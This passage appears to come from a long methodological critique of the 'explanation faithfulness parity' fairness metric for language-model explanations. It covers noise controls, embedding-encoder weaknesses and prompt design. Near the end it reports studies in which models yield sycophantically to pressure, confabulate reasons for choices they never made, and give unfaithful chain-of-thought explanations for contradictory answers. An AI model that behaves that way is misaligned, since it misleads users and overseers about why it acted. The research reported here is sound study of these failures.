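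The overall size of the disparities doesn't affect these *p*-values either, because the test uses only their ranks. If every EFP disparity had been a million times smaller, the *p*-value would have been the same. Pairs with no difference can raise the *p*-value, because the test drops them and the sample shrinks. This may explain why the largest of the eight *p*-values, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶², is for the number of distinct reasons. Two explanations can easily contain the same number of reasons, whereas two cosine similarities are rarely exactly equal.

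All 40 of Veldanda's tests on absolute differences within demographic categories were significant, but far fewer were when he kept the signs of the differences. For five of the other metrics, he subtracted one group's score from the other's and tested whether the differences tended to go in one direction. He did this for five demographic categories, which makes 25 tests. Four reached the usual threshold of 0.05, where about one would be expected by chance, and none of the four concerned race.

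This criticism does not apply to the mitigation experiment, where Veldanda compared one set of absolute differences with another. That test can fail, and it did in 26 of the 32 comparisons. The drop in EFP disparity needs an explanation, but the significance test for the original disparities is no evidence that demographic groups had anything to do with them.

### The missing control

A better test would compare the disparities with those between names from the same demographic group. If an auditor changes "Todd" to "Greg", another name common among white American men, the model will probably write slightly different texts and the levels will differ a little. That difference is the noise baseline, and only a clearly larger disparity between Todd and Darnell would point to race.

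Modest noise could account for the typical disparity in Veldanda's data. If each person's level were normally distributed around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.043, the median gap between two people would be 0.041, the same as the median he reports. But the mean gap would be only about 0.05, compared with his 0.126, so this noise could not produce the extreme gaps, most of which seem to come from GPT-OSS.

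Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the problem, because a different name in the prompt can change which token is most likely, even when the name carries no demographic information. Repeated runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 can also give different answers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, measures this variation. It also includes the control that Veldanda's study lacks, which replaces a name with another from the same demographic group (for example, "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both names of Black women).

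Controls like this have overturned apparent findings of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

They then reanalysed a study that had reported language models were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of their messages. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrases, and all five concerned colourful language rather than gender.

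Running the same prompt several times is a weaker control. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects in one analysis exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when they used paraphrases as the control instead. They also found that paraphrases that altered more words changed more answers. Changing a name alters only a few words, so a fair control for EFP should also alter only a few. Using another name from the same group does this almost perfectly.

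Using paraphrases as a control can make a test too strict, because rewording a medical case may slightly change its meaning. Yang and colleagues therefore caution against treating a null result as proof that a model has no bias. They did find bias with the same method in another task, where changing the gender in short biographies from male to female made models less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse. This effect was clearly larger than that of a paraphrase.

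An effect can also look slightly larger after comparison with a placebo. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested five models with a placebo, inserting the word "standing" where other versions of the prompt had "White" or "Black". The placebo lowered the models' average score by 0.008, while "Black" raised it by 0.102. Subtracting the placebo effect gave a shift of 0.110, so adding a word could not by itself explain the result.

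Using several names per group also lets an auditor tell whether a model responds to race or to something peculiar to one name, such as "Darnell". In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex and measured how much the models' answers varied when nothing about the patient changed. In their larger study, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction. The models differed far more from each other. For the same reference patient, they recommended the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The study tested decisions rather than explanations, and Young and Matthews say they could not exclude moderate differences in opioid prescribing. But it shows that demographic effects can be small compared with everything else that affects a model's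 output.

For EFP, a control with two names per group might produce levels like these (the numbers are invented):

| | Todd | Greg | Darnell | Jamal | Average gap within groups | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Model B** | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Model A's outputs differ as much between the two white men as between men of different races, so its disparities are not evidence of racial bias. Model B clearly separates the racial groups. With enough templates, Veldanda's test would find a significant disparity in both models, because none of the gaps is zero.

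The auditor could then subtract the average gap within groups from the average gap between groups for each template *i*:

$$\Delta_i = d_i^{\text{between}} - d_i^{\text{within}}$$

Unlike an absolute difference, Δ can be negative. The Wilcoxon test would work as intended on these values, and a significant result would mean that changing the group matters more than changing the name. With four names instead of two, the benchmark would need about 3,200 texts rather than 1,600.

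An auditor could also collect many texts for each group. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) does this, comparing whole groups of outputs to reduce the effect of random variation. It defines fairness as an expected difference below some tolerance. This is more useful than requiring a difference of zero, since two texts about different people will almost never be exactly the same distance from their contrastive explanations.

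A model that wrote the same empty sentences about Todd, Greg, Darnell and Jamal would pass all of these tests. Its gaps would be close to zero within and between groups, so an auditor would correctly conclude that it treated the four men alike. The auditor would not learn whether the model had given any of them a reason.

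## What embedding similarity adds to the score

Veldanda warns that the encoder's behaviour could affect EFP but doesn't estimate by how much. Other researchers have measured how encoders respond to changes in topic, negation and style, and their results suggest that the effect could easily exceed 0.041, the median disparity Veldanda reports.

### From a paragraph to a vector

Veldanda names only one encoder, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, and its model card describes how it works. The encoder splits a text into word pieces (whole words or fragments of words). A neural network gives each piece a vector that also reflects the words around it, so "match" gets different vectors in "a strong match for this role" and "a football match". The encoder then averages these vectors (mean pooling) and rescales the average to length 1. The result is a single list of 768 numbers, whether the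 text is a sentence or a paragraph.

For vectors of length 1, the distance that EFP uses has a simple geometric meaning:

$$1 - \cos(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - b \rVert^2$$

An EFP level is therefore half the squared distance between the two averages.

The developers trained the encoder on about 1.17 billion pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. In each training step, the encoder received a batch of pairs and had to pick out the true partner of each text from the other texts in the batch. For a text $a_i$ with partner $b_i$, the quantity to minimise is

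$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\lambda \cos(a_i, b_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \cos(a_i, b_j)}}$$

where λ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all the candidate partners. The loss is small when the true partner has a much higher cosine than the rest.

The other candidates come from randomly chosen pairs, so they are usually about something else. The encoder can generally match a comment about mortgages with its reply by finding the only other text about mortgages. About 62% of the pairs come from Reddit comments, and a reply counts as the correct match even if it contradicts the comment. Only 277,230 examples, roughly one in 4,200, come from datasets that label whether one sentence contradicts another, though the share in actual training may differ because the developers sampled some datasets more heavily than others. This training therefore rewards the encoder much more for recognising topics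 than for separating a claim from its denial.

### Topic counts for more than stance

Arguments for and against a claim usually share a lot of vocabulary. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) calls an argument on the right topic but the wrong side a "hard negative", and identifies such arguments as the main difficulty for a search engine that has to find support for one side. The two explanations in an EFP pair are related in the same way, since they concern the same person and application but support opposite outcomes.

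Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, 2025) measured how far various changes to a sentence move its embedding. They chose 1,200 words, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences around them, and calculated the average angle between the embeddings of the original sentences and their variants. The table gives their results for SBERT, an encoder related to all-mpnet-base-v2. The last column converts each average angle into the distance that EFP uses. This conversion is approximate because the average of many cosines is not the cosine of the average angle.

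| Change to the sentence | Average angle | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.13° | 0.05 |
| Active voice changed to passive | 25.12° | 0.09 |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.21° | 0.11 |
| Statement turned into a question | 33.01° | 0.16 |
| Negation added | 38.48° | 0.22 |
| Statement turned into an exclamation | 38.61° | 0.22 |
| Paraphrase | 42.59° | 0.26 |
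| Same word used in a different sense | 75.49° | 0.75 |

The sentences in the last row share a word but are generally about different subjects. By this measure, a change of subject counts more than three times as much as a negation.

The usual definition of similarity in this field also depends first on topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the scale that human annotators use, rescaled from 0 to 1. Texts on different topics get 0, texts that share a topic but little else get 0.2, and equivalent texts get 1. Cao points out that the scale does not account for negation. An encoder can do well on such a benchmark while placing contradictory sentences close together.

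Both explanations in an EFP pair cover the same topic, so most levels should fall in the lower part of the range. A digression can then have a large effect. If the explanation for Todd's rejection ended with two paragraphs about management courses and the one for his shortlisting did not, his level might rise sharply even though the reasons for the decision stayed the same.

### Weak response to negation and antonyms

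*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder Veldanda names, to compare three sentences with "Global warming is real."

| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real." | 0.72 | 0.28 |

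The denial is closer to the original than the emphatic agreement is. If these were explanations in an audit, EFP would measure a smaller change when the claim was reversed than when it was restated more emphatically.

Longer sentences can show the same pattern. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) used the SONAR encoder to compare versions of a long sentence from a US government document, which said that additional funding "may be available" for a grants programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The cosine distance was therefore twice as large for the trivial rewording (0.04) as for the reversal (0.02). The encoder may have responded only to the number of added words, which was two for the rewording and one for the negation.

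These are single examples, but Cao found the same weakness in larger tests of ten encoders. In one test, each encoder was given an original sentence and had to choose which of two others was closer in meaning. People had rated one as nearly equivalent to the original, and the other was the original with a simple negation. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 chose the negated sentence about 29% of the time. In a harder test, the correct paraphrase combined a negation with an antonym, as when "the road was not dangerous" restates "the road was safe". Here all-mpnet-base-v2 was right 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three options. Eight newer encoders averaged 58.6%.

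Replacing a single word with its antonym also has little effect on the embedding. Mahajan and colleagues found that this moved the SBERT embedding 27 degrees, only slightly more than changing a sentence from active to passive. They suggest that the large overlap in wording may hide the one word that differs.

For EFP, this weakness mostly affects explanations that cite the same fact for both outcomes. The grounded lender told Maria that a debt ratio of 41% was "too much" in one letter and "acceptable" in the other. A reader would notice the reversal, but the letters' embeddings may barely differ. A low level can therefore mean that the explanation hardly changed, or that it changed in a way the embeddings barely capture. If the model cites one fact for both outcomes for Maria and two different facts for another applicant, the other applicant's explanations will probably get a higher level,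 even if both sets are equally faithful.

### Length and truncation

The encoder may also miss part of a long explanation. According to Sentence Transformers, all-mpnet-base-v2 cuts off any input after 384 word pieces by default, and its developers limited training texts to 128 tokens. One of its configuration files gives a limit of 512, but Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers confirmed in *max model size / max seq length* that the limit is 384.

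Veldanda allowed explanations of up to 512 tokens. If he used this encoder for EFP with its default settings, a 512-token explanation would lose about the last quarter of its text, though the exact share depends on how the language model and the encoder split words. Writers often state the main reason or the conclusion at the end. If Todd's rejection spent 400 tokens on his strengths before mentioning that he has supervised just two people, his level would be the same as if the model had left that out. The encoder's limit is somewhat under 300 words of ordinary English. Veldanda publishes differences in word count but not the word counts themselves, so it is unclear how many explanations exceeded the limit.

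Averaging also makes a small change count for less in a longer text, even when the text fits. Suppose two explanations of *n* word pieces differ in only one piece, and ignore that piece's influence on its neighbours. The two averages then differ by 1/*n* of the difference between the vectors for that piece. Since the distance in EFP grows with the square of this difference, the level is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². If a one-word change in a 50-word explanation gives a level of 0.04, the same change in a 100-word explanation gives about 0.01. Real encoders deviate from this because changing one word also alters the vectors around it, but Kersting and colleagues likewise warn that cosine similarity is least reliable for small, important changes in larger blocks of text.

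In Veldanda's comparison, women received explanations that were on average 17.3 words longer than men's. If the extra words are similar for both outcomes, women's levels will tend to be slightly lower than men's, even when the reasons change just as much with the decision.

The 512-token limit might also explain Qwen3's very short answers. Qwen3 can write a scratchpad of reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda removed the scratchpads before computing his metrics. If the limit included the scratchpad, a long one would have left little room for the answer. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, so the limit could have affected it too. A blank or clipped contrastive explanation would raise the EFP level and leave the seven other metrics unchanged, so the problem would have been easy to miss. This is speculative, but anyone with the original texts could check it by counting the words in each.

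### Style

A faithful explanation can be formal or friendly, confident or hesitant. A faithfulness score would ideally ignore these differences, but the encoders that Mahajan and colleagues tested respond strongly to them. In SBERT, turning a statement into an exclamation moved the embedding as far as negating it did, and paraphrasing moved it further. In all seven models they tested, including five large language models, exclamations moved the embedding more than negations did. Paraphrases also moved it more than negations in every model except SimCSE, where paraphrases and negations moved it almost equally.

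These comparisons are limited because a paraphrase may change most of the words in a sentence, while a negation may add only one. The sentences were also synthetic and much shorter than the explanations in an audit. However, an EFP audit cannot control how many words change between a model's two explanations, so the same imbalance could affect its results.

Veldanda's data suggest that style varies a good deal. The explanations for the two people in a pair differed by an average of two school grades in reading level and also differed in hedging. These figures compare texts about different people, whereas an EFP level compares two texts about the same person. But if changing a name can alter style that much, changing the stated decision might too. For instance, a model could write rejections as cautious formal letters and approvals as cheerful notes. Every EFP level would then include the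 distance between the two styles. If the model switched style for Todd but not for Darnell, the difference would appear as a disparity in faithfulness.

Hedging is a particular concern because models may hedge more when they justify an unfavourable outcome. In the global-warming example, the sentence about insufficient evidence was further from the original than the outright denial.

### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

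Some encoders produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. Cao found that most encoders gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 for sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar, but the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. Similarly, Mahajan and colleagues found that random pairs of words had higher similarities in OpenELM, LLaMA and OpenAI's ADA than in older encoders.

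A simple model shows the effect on EFP. Suppose every embedding contains the same fixed component, which makes up a share *c* of its squared length. The fixed component contributes *c* to every cosine, so the level becomes

$$\text{EFP}_{\text{observed}} = (1 - c) \times \text{EFP}_{\text{rest}}$$

where the last term is the level that the remaining components would give on their own. If *c* is 0.6, a level of 0.50 falls to 0.20 and a disparity of 0.10 falls to 0.04. The ranking of pairs stays the same, so an auditor could still compare models that all went through one encoder. A fixed cut-off, however, would be meaningless without naming the encoder.

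If Veldanda's unnamed encoder never produced similarities below 0.6, no level could exceed 0.4, and neither could any disparity. But GPT-OSS's average disparity in legal cases was 0.503, so the encoder must have a wider range, unless the texts behind this figure included blanks or other abnormal outputs with similarities below the usual range. An auditor who repeated his study with an E5 encoder would probably find smaller disparities in the same texts.

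The scale can also shift between subjects when the encoder stays the same. Kersting and colleagues found that the best cosine-distance cut-off was 0.20 for detecting false answers about US regulations and 0.42 for detecting unfamiliar sentences in literature. They were arguing for an alternative to cosine distance, and the two tasks differ in other ways. But the result is a reason for caution when comparing EFP across hiring, medicine, credit and law, since a disparity of 0.10 may not mean the same thing in each.

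### Topic, stance and style in one formula

The following model is an illustration, not an account of how any real encoder works. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a topic part, a stance part and a style part, which are at right angles to each other. Their squared lengths are *T*, *S* and *N*, and the whole embedding has length 1:

$$T + S + N = 1$$

When the decision is reversed, assume that the topic part stays the same, the stance part changes sign, and the style part is replaced by an unrelated one of equal length. The cosine is then the sum of three products. Topic contributes *T*, stance contributes −*S*, and style contributes 0, because unrelated style parts are at right angles. So

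$$\text{EFP} = 1 - (T - S) = 2S + N$$

Stance counts twice because it moves to the opposite side, and style counts once. Two very different pairs of explanations can have the same score:

| | Topic (*T*) | Stance (*S*) | Style (*N*) | EFP level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracks the decision** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| **Mostly changes style** | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2 × 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.15 |

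Stance accounts for two-thirds of the level in the top row and just over a quarter in the bottom row. If Todd's explanations were in the top row and Darnell's in the bottom, the disparity would be zero.

Style can also create a disparity when stance is equal. Suppose Todd's explanations are again in the top row, and Darnell's have the same stance part, 0.05, but a style part of 0.17. Darnell's level is then 0.27, a disparity of 0.12. This is close to the mean of 0.126 that Veldanda reports, and here it comes entirely from style.

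The model has no separate part for reasons, although auditors most want to detect a change of reasons. If a fourth part, *R*, represented the reasons and changed to an unrelated one along with the decision, the level would be 2*S* + *N* + *R*, so a new reason and a new style would have the same weight.

The assumption that style varies independently also matters. If the two style parts have a cosine of *r* instead of 0, the formula becomes

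$$\text{EFP} = 2S + (1 - r)N$$

This suggests another possible reason for the mitigation experiment's results. Suppose that without a prefix, GPT-OSS's explanations for one person have *S* = 0.01, *N* = 0.40 and *r* = 0, which gives a level of 0.42. If a prefix leads the model to use one format for both outcomes, *r* might rise to 0.95 and the level would fall to 0.04, with no change in stance. Disparities would then be small as well. Veldanda found that most differences in style between people persisted with the prefixes, but this doesn't rule out this possibility, because he compared one person's explanation with another's, while *r* concerns two explanations for the same person.

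### Would a better encoder help?

For negation, defenders of EFP could make a good case that the fault lies in particular encoders and that better ones already exist. Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 to place a sentence close to a hedged version of itself and far from a negated one. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity with the emphatic agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

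They also tested the new encoder, HedgeMPNet, on the NevIR benchmark. Each item has two documents and two queries, and the encoder must match both queries correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The original encoder scored 8.1% and HedgeMPNet scored 40.6%, but the average score on general retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 with the original to 35.8 with HedgeMPNet.

Cao's method leaves the encoder unchanged. It calculates how much each embedding coordinate helps place a paraphrase closer to the original sentence than a negated sentence, then gives the most helpful coordinates more weight. With only 200 training examples, all-mpnet-base-v2 improved from about 32% to 45% on the test that combines negations and antonyms. The best encoder in the study, which builds on a large language model, improved from 82% to 87%.

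An auditor could also give both texts to one model instead of embedding them separately. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, scored 74% on NevIR when Truong and colleagues gave it the query and both documents together. The entailment score that Raj and colleagues tested had a similar advantage over embeddings.

To remove topic and style altogether, an auditor could use a method from stance detection research. *TATA* (2023) trains part of a model to place texts with the same stance close together, whatever their topic, and texts with different stances far apart. This method would come close to measuring *S* alone.

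For EFP, though, an encoder that is more sensitive to stance can make generic explanations look better. An encoder that handled negation well would place Darnell's two generic texts far apart because they contradict each other, and his level would rise, perhaps above Todd's. The global-warming sentences show how large the effect could be. HedgeMPNet puts the claim and its denial 0.61 apart, although neither sentence contains a reason.

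Even a perfect encoder would process only the texts. Suppose two lenders' models write identical letters about missed payments and steady employment, but one model bases its decisions on those factors and the other only on the length of the loan. The two lenders will have the same EFP levels with any encoder. An auditor could tell them apart by resubmitting an application with a shorter loan and seeing which model changed its decision.

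## What the paired prompts add to the score

The prompts can distort EFP in ways that a better encoder would not fix. Veldanda lists "prompt symmetry" among the things that may influence EFP but does not explain the term. Explanations can look alike because their prompts are nearly identical, whatever reasons they give, or look different because the prompts word the outcomes unequally, even when the explanations give no real reasons.

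### Prompts that share almost all their text

An auditor might send these two prompts about Todd:

- "Todd Harris has worked on the warehouse floor for six years and has supervised two people. He applied to be a shift manager. The company rejected him. Explain the decision."
- "Todd Harris has worked on the warehouse floor for six years and has supervised two people. He applied to be a shift manager. The company shortlisted him. Explain the decision."

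Only one of the 30 words differs. If the model starts each explanation by retelling Todd's career, much of the text will be the same for both outcomes. His EFP level will then be low even if the reasons that follow have nothing in common.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a share *s* of each explanation restates the case, the rest gives reasons, and the encoder averages the vectors of all the words. Suppose also that the restated part and the two sets of reasons have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Then

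$$\text{EFP} = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

| Share of each text that restates the case | EFP level |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.10 |

The reasons change completely in every row. If half of each explanation for Todd restates the case, and three-quarters of each explanation for Darnell does, the disparity is 0.40, although both men's reasons depend equally on the outcome. Real reasons for rejecting and shortlisting the same man would not be at right angles, so real levels would be lower, but restating the case would still reduce those levels.

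Deleting every sentence that repeats the prompt would not solve this, because a grounded explanation has to mention facts from the file. "Todd has only supervised two people" repeats the prompt, but it may also be the reason. A text that repeats the whole file includes the same facts without showing which of them mattered.

### Outcomes with unequal wording

The opposite problem is easiest to see in a medical case:

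- "Anna has had stomach pain since this morning. The nurse assigned her to standard care. Explain the decision."
- "Anna has had stomach pain since this morning. The nurse assigned her to urgent care. Explain the decision."

"Standard" fits almost any description of a patient, whereas "urgent" tends to appear with words like "severe" and "immediately". Even if a model's explanations contained nothing specific to Anna, the two texts would probably still be quite different, and her EFP level would rise. Outcomes such as "the slower queue" and "the faster queue" would be better matched.

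For legal cases, Veldanda mentions only "risk classification", which could mean a contrast between high and low risk or between two neighbouring categories. Even "rejected" has no single opposite. A company could shortlist, interview or hire a candidate, and a model might justify each outcome differently. This is another reason not to compare EFP levels across domains.

Both people in a pair get the same wording, so these effects partly cancel out in the disparity. They don't cancel out if the model retells more of the case for Darnell than for Todd, or if the word "urgent" changes its explanation more for one patient than for another. A paraphrase control that states the same outcome in two ways, such as "rejected him" and "did not shortlist him", would help here too. If those two explanations are as far apart as the explanations for "rejected" and "shortlisted", the level gives little information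 about the decision.

Much smaller changes than these can affect a model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models react to spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy. The paper notes that faithfulness tests often alter the input but rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

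### Decisions that the model did not make

A more serious problem is that the model makes no decision in an EFP test, because the prompt already contains one. No company assessed Todd, and neither did the model. Its text can fit his file well or badly, but it has no decision process to report, faithfully or unfaithfully. EFP therefore measures how a model responds when told to argue for one side and then for the other.

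Veldanda argues that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, cannot explain the disparities because his prompts express no opinion. This may rule out agreement with a stated opinion, but a prompt that gives the model an outcome to justify already determines which side it has to argue for.

Defenders of EFP could reply that companies do use models in this way. A bank, for example, might make decisions with a scorecard and use a language model only to write the letters. But if the prompt contained only the applicant's details and the outcome, the reasons in the model's letters would be guesses, and EFP would not show whether they were correct.

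An auditor could also let the model decide first and explain afterwards, but this would help with only one of the two texts that EFP always needs. If the model chose to reject Todd, it could explain the rejection faithfully, but in arguing for shortlisting him it would still be defending a decision it had not made.

An explanation that comes after the decision can still be faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes this point about post-hoc reasoning, which it defines as reasoning that a model generates once the conclusion is already established. A loan officer who decides on Monday and writes the letter on Tuesday can report her reasons accurately. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns of explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers", and in an EFP test the auditor is the one who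 commits the model to the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model decided. This suits the texts in an EFP audit. A hiring manager might find it useful to read the best case for and against Todd, but would judge the two texts by the quality of their arguments, not by how much they differed.

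### How people justify choices they did not make

Psychologists have studied what people write or say when they defend a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe an experiment they had published a year earlier. They showed volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs and asked the volunteers why they had chosen the face now in front of them.

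The volunteers detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed one, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no differences in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards showed the volunteers had not simply been afraid to mention that something odd was going on. He and his colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

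For the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues collected new explanations from 80 people and looked for differences in wording that the raters might have missed. After removing the swaps that volunteers had noticed, they had 228 genuine explanations and 163 that followed a swap. They counted features such as hedges, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, and analysed short and long explanations separately.

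Only two differences were significant, both in the long explanations. Genuine explanations had more nouns (8.9% of words, compared with 7.8% in the others) and more positive adjectives (4.7%, compared with 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the earlier experiment. The paper's summary lists 53 comparisons, so one would expect two or three significant results by chance alone.

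Johansson and colleagues also used latent semantic analysis, an older method that represents words as vectors based on the words that appear near them. They averaged the word vectors in each explanation, then measured the distance between the average genuine explanation and the average explanation after a swap. They shuffled the explanations between the two groups 200 times to estimate how large a distance chance would produce. The method suggested that men's explanations were closer to abstract words such as "analysis", while women's were closer to words for parts of the body. But across both the word counts and the vectors, they found very few differences between genuine explanations and those that followed a swap.

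This doesn't prove that the genuine explanations were faithful. Volunteers may also have invented reasons for choices they really made, and Johansson and colleagues had no independent record of the volunteers' reasons. Modern encoders might detect differences that the older method missed. Still, the experiments show that the wording of an explanation can reveal little about whether its author made the choice.

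Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of answers from an AI system and picked the better one. Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. In 21% of cases, the justification drew on the answer they had rejected, and in 34.5% it drew on the one they had actually chosen. Another 35.5% of the justifications were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Generic text suits both outcomes equally well, so its author can keep using it after the outcome changes. (Language models sorted the justifications into these categories, and Wu reports a manual check.)

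### How models justify choices they did not make

Wu also tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model first chose the better answer and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. A control condition used the same wording but named the model's actual choice. In another condition, Wu named the actual choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

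| Condition | How often models accepted the other answer |
|---|---|
| **Calm false statement about the choice** | 1.5% or less in nine models, 4.1% to 33.0% in six |
| **Pressure to reconsider** | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

The median leaves out two models because a coding error had combined the false statement with the pressure.

In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 detected 99 of the 100 false statements and accepted one. In that case, the model first described an answer as unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu falsely told the model that it had preferred that answer, it described the same answer as focused and clear.

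Most models can recognise a false statement about their own choice, but some seem to need a written record of their reasons. When Wu limited the first reply to the choice alone, four of the fifteen models accepted significantly more false statements, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models noticed nearly every false statement with or without their earlier reasons, and one model did better without them.

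An EFP prompt provides no earlier choice to check, so even the models that did best in Wu's test have no basis for objecting that the decision is not their own. Two of the fifteen, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, are also in Veldanda's benchmark.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examined a case where a model claims to have made a choice it cannot have made. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had his software write the reply "DONE" for them. Every run of a given model therefore reached exactly the same state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, each model's answers were spread across all ten.

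He next let the model name an option at random and kept that answer in the conversation. The model then preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations also followed it. In a control condition, he stated in advance that the choice was option 8 because it was even-numbered. The models then gave that reason when he asked for one.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. The outcome stated in an EFP prompt works much like the named option, because the model builds its explanation around whichever outcome the prompt states. His study is a preprint on two models, and its main text gives no figures for the explanations. But the control condition suggests a useful change to EFP. If the prompt said that the company rejected Todd because he had supervised only two people, an auditor could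 check whether the explanation gave that reason.

### Refusals and truncated answers

Some of the extreme EFP scores may come from blank or cut-off texts, and perhaps also from refusals caused by the stipulated decisions, though both explanations are conjectures. A contrastive prompt can require a model to defend an indefensible decision, such as standard care for a patient with clear signs of a heart attack. The model might refuse, or it might object at such length that it reaches the 512-token limit before giving any reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that altered inputs can cause refusals, especially when the changes make the text unnatural.

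If a model defended both outcomes for Todd but refused to defend one for Darnell, the refusal would raise only Darnell's level, much as a blank would. A refusal would have stayed in the data, unlike the texts lost to API errors.

Veldanda's averages allow a rough test. Suppose a normal pair has a disparity of 0.05 and a pair with one faulty text has a disparity of 0.70. The share of faulty pairs needed to produce a mean disparity *m* is then

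$$f = \frac{m - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05}$$

Suppose also that only contrastive explanations fail, each independently with probability *q*. If both people's contrastive explanations fail, both levels are high and the disparity stays small. A large disparity requires exactly one of the two to fail, which happens in a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) of pairs, at most 50%.

| | Mean disparity | Share of faulty pairs needed | Failure rate needed |
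|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 32B** | 0.128 | 12% | 6% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 0.344 | 45% | 35% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B, legal cases** | 0.503 | 70% | No rate is high enough |

A failure rate of 6% seems realistic for Qwen3, given its occasional very short answers. GPT-OSS would have had to fail on about a third of its contrastive explanations. That rate is high, but Command-A, one of the models in Wu's experiment, lost 31% of its trials to content moderation.

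Random failures are a poor explanation for the legal cases. They would have to affect 14 of the 20 pairs, and even at the 50% maximum this would happen only about 6% of the time. Failures that depended on the name could explain the figure, for example if GPT-OSS regularly refused to call one defendant high-risk but agreed to for the other. That would be unequal treatment in which requests the model refused, not in how faithful its explanations were.

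Veldanda saved all the responses, so he could check this without any new queries. He could flag every text that is very short, contains a refusal or reaches the token limit, and recalculate the disparities without the affected pairs. If GPT-OSS's average fell from 0.344 to about 0.05, the conjecture would be right. If it hardly changed, faulty texts would not be the main cause. Rerunning the prompts whose responses were cut off, with a higher token limit, would show how much the limit contributed.

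### Reversed questions

Paired prompts can work well when logic determines how the two answers should relate. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X larger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y larger than X?" Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one answer must be yes. A model that gives the same answer to both has contradicted itself, even if each explanation sounds sensible.

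In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and one explanation gave the correct reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The reason given in one explanation for this second answer was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. If the model's answers really depended on that principle, it should have applied to the first question too.

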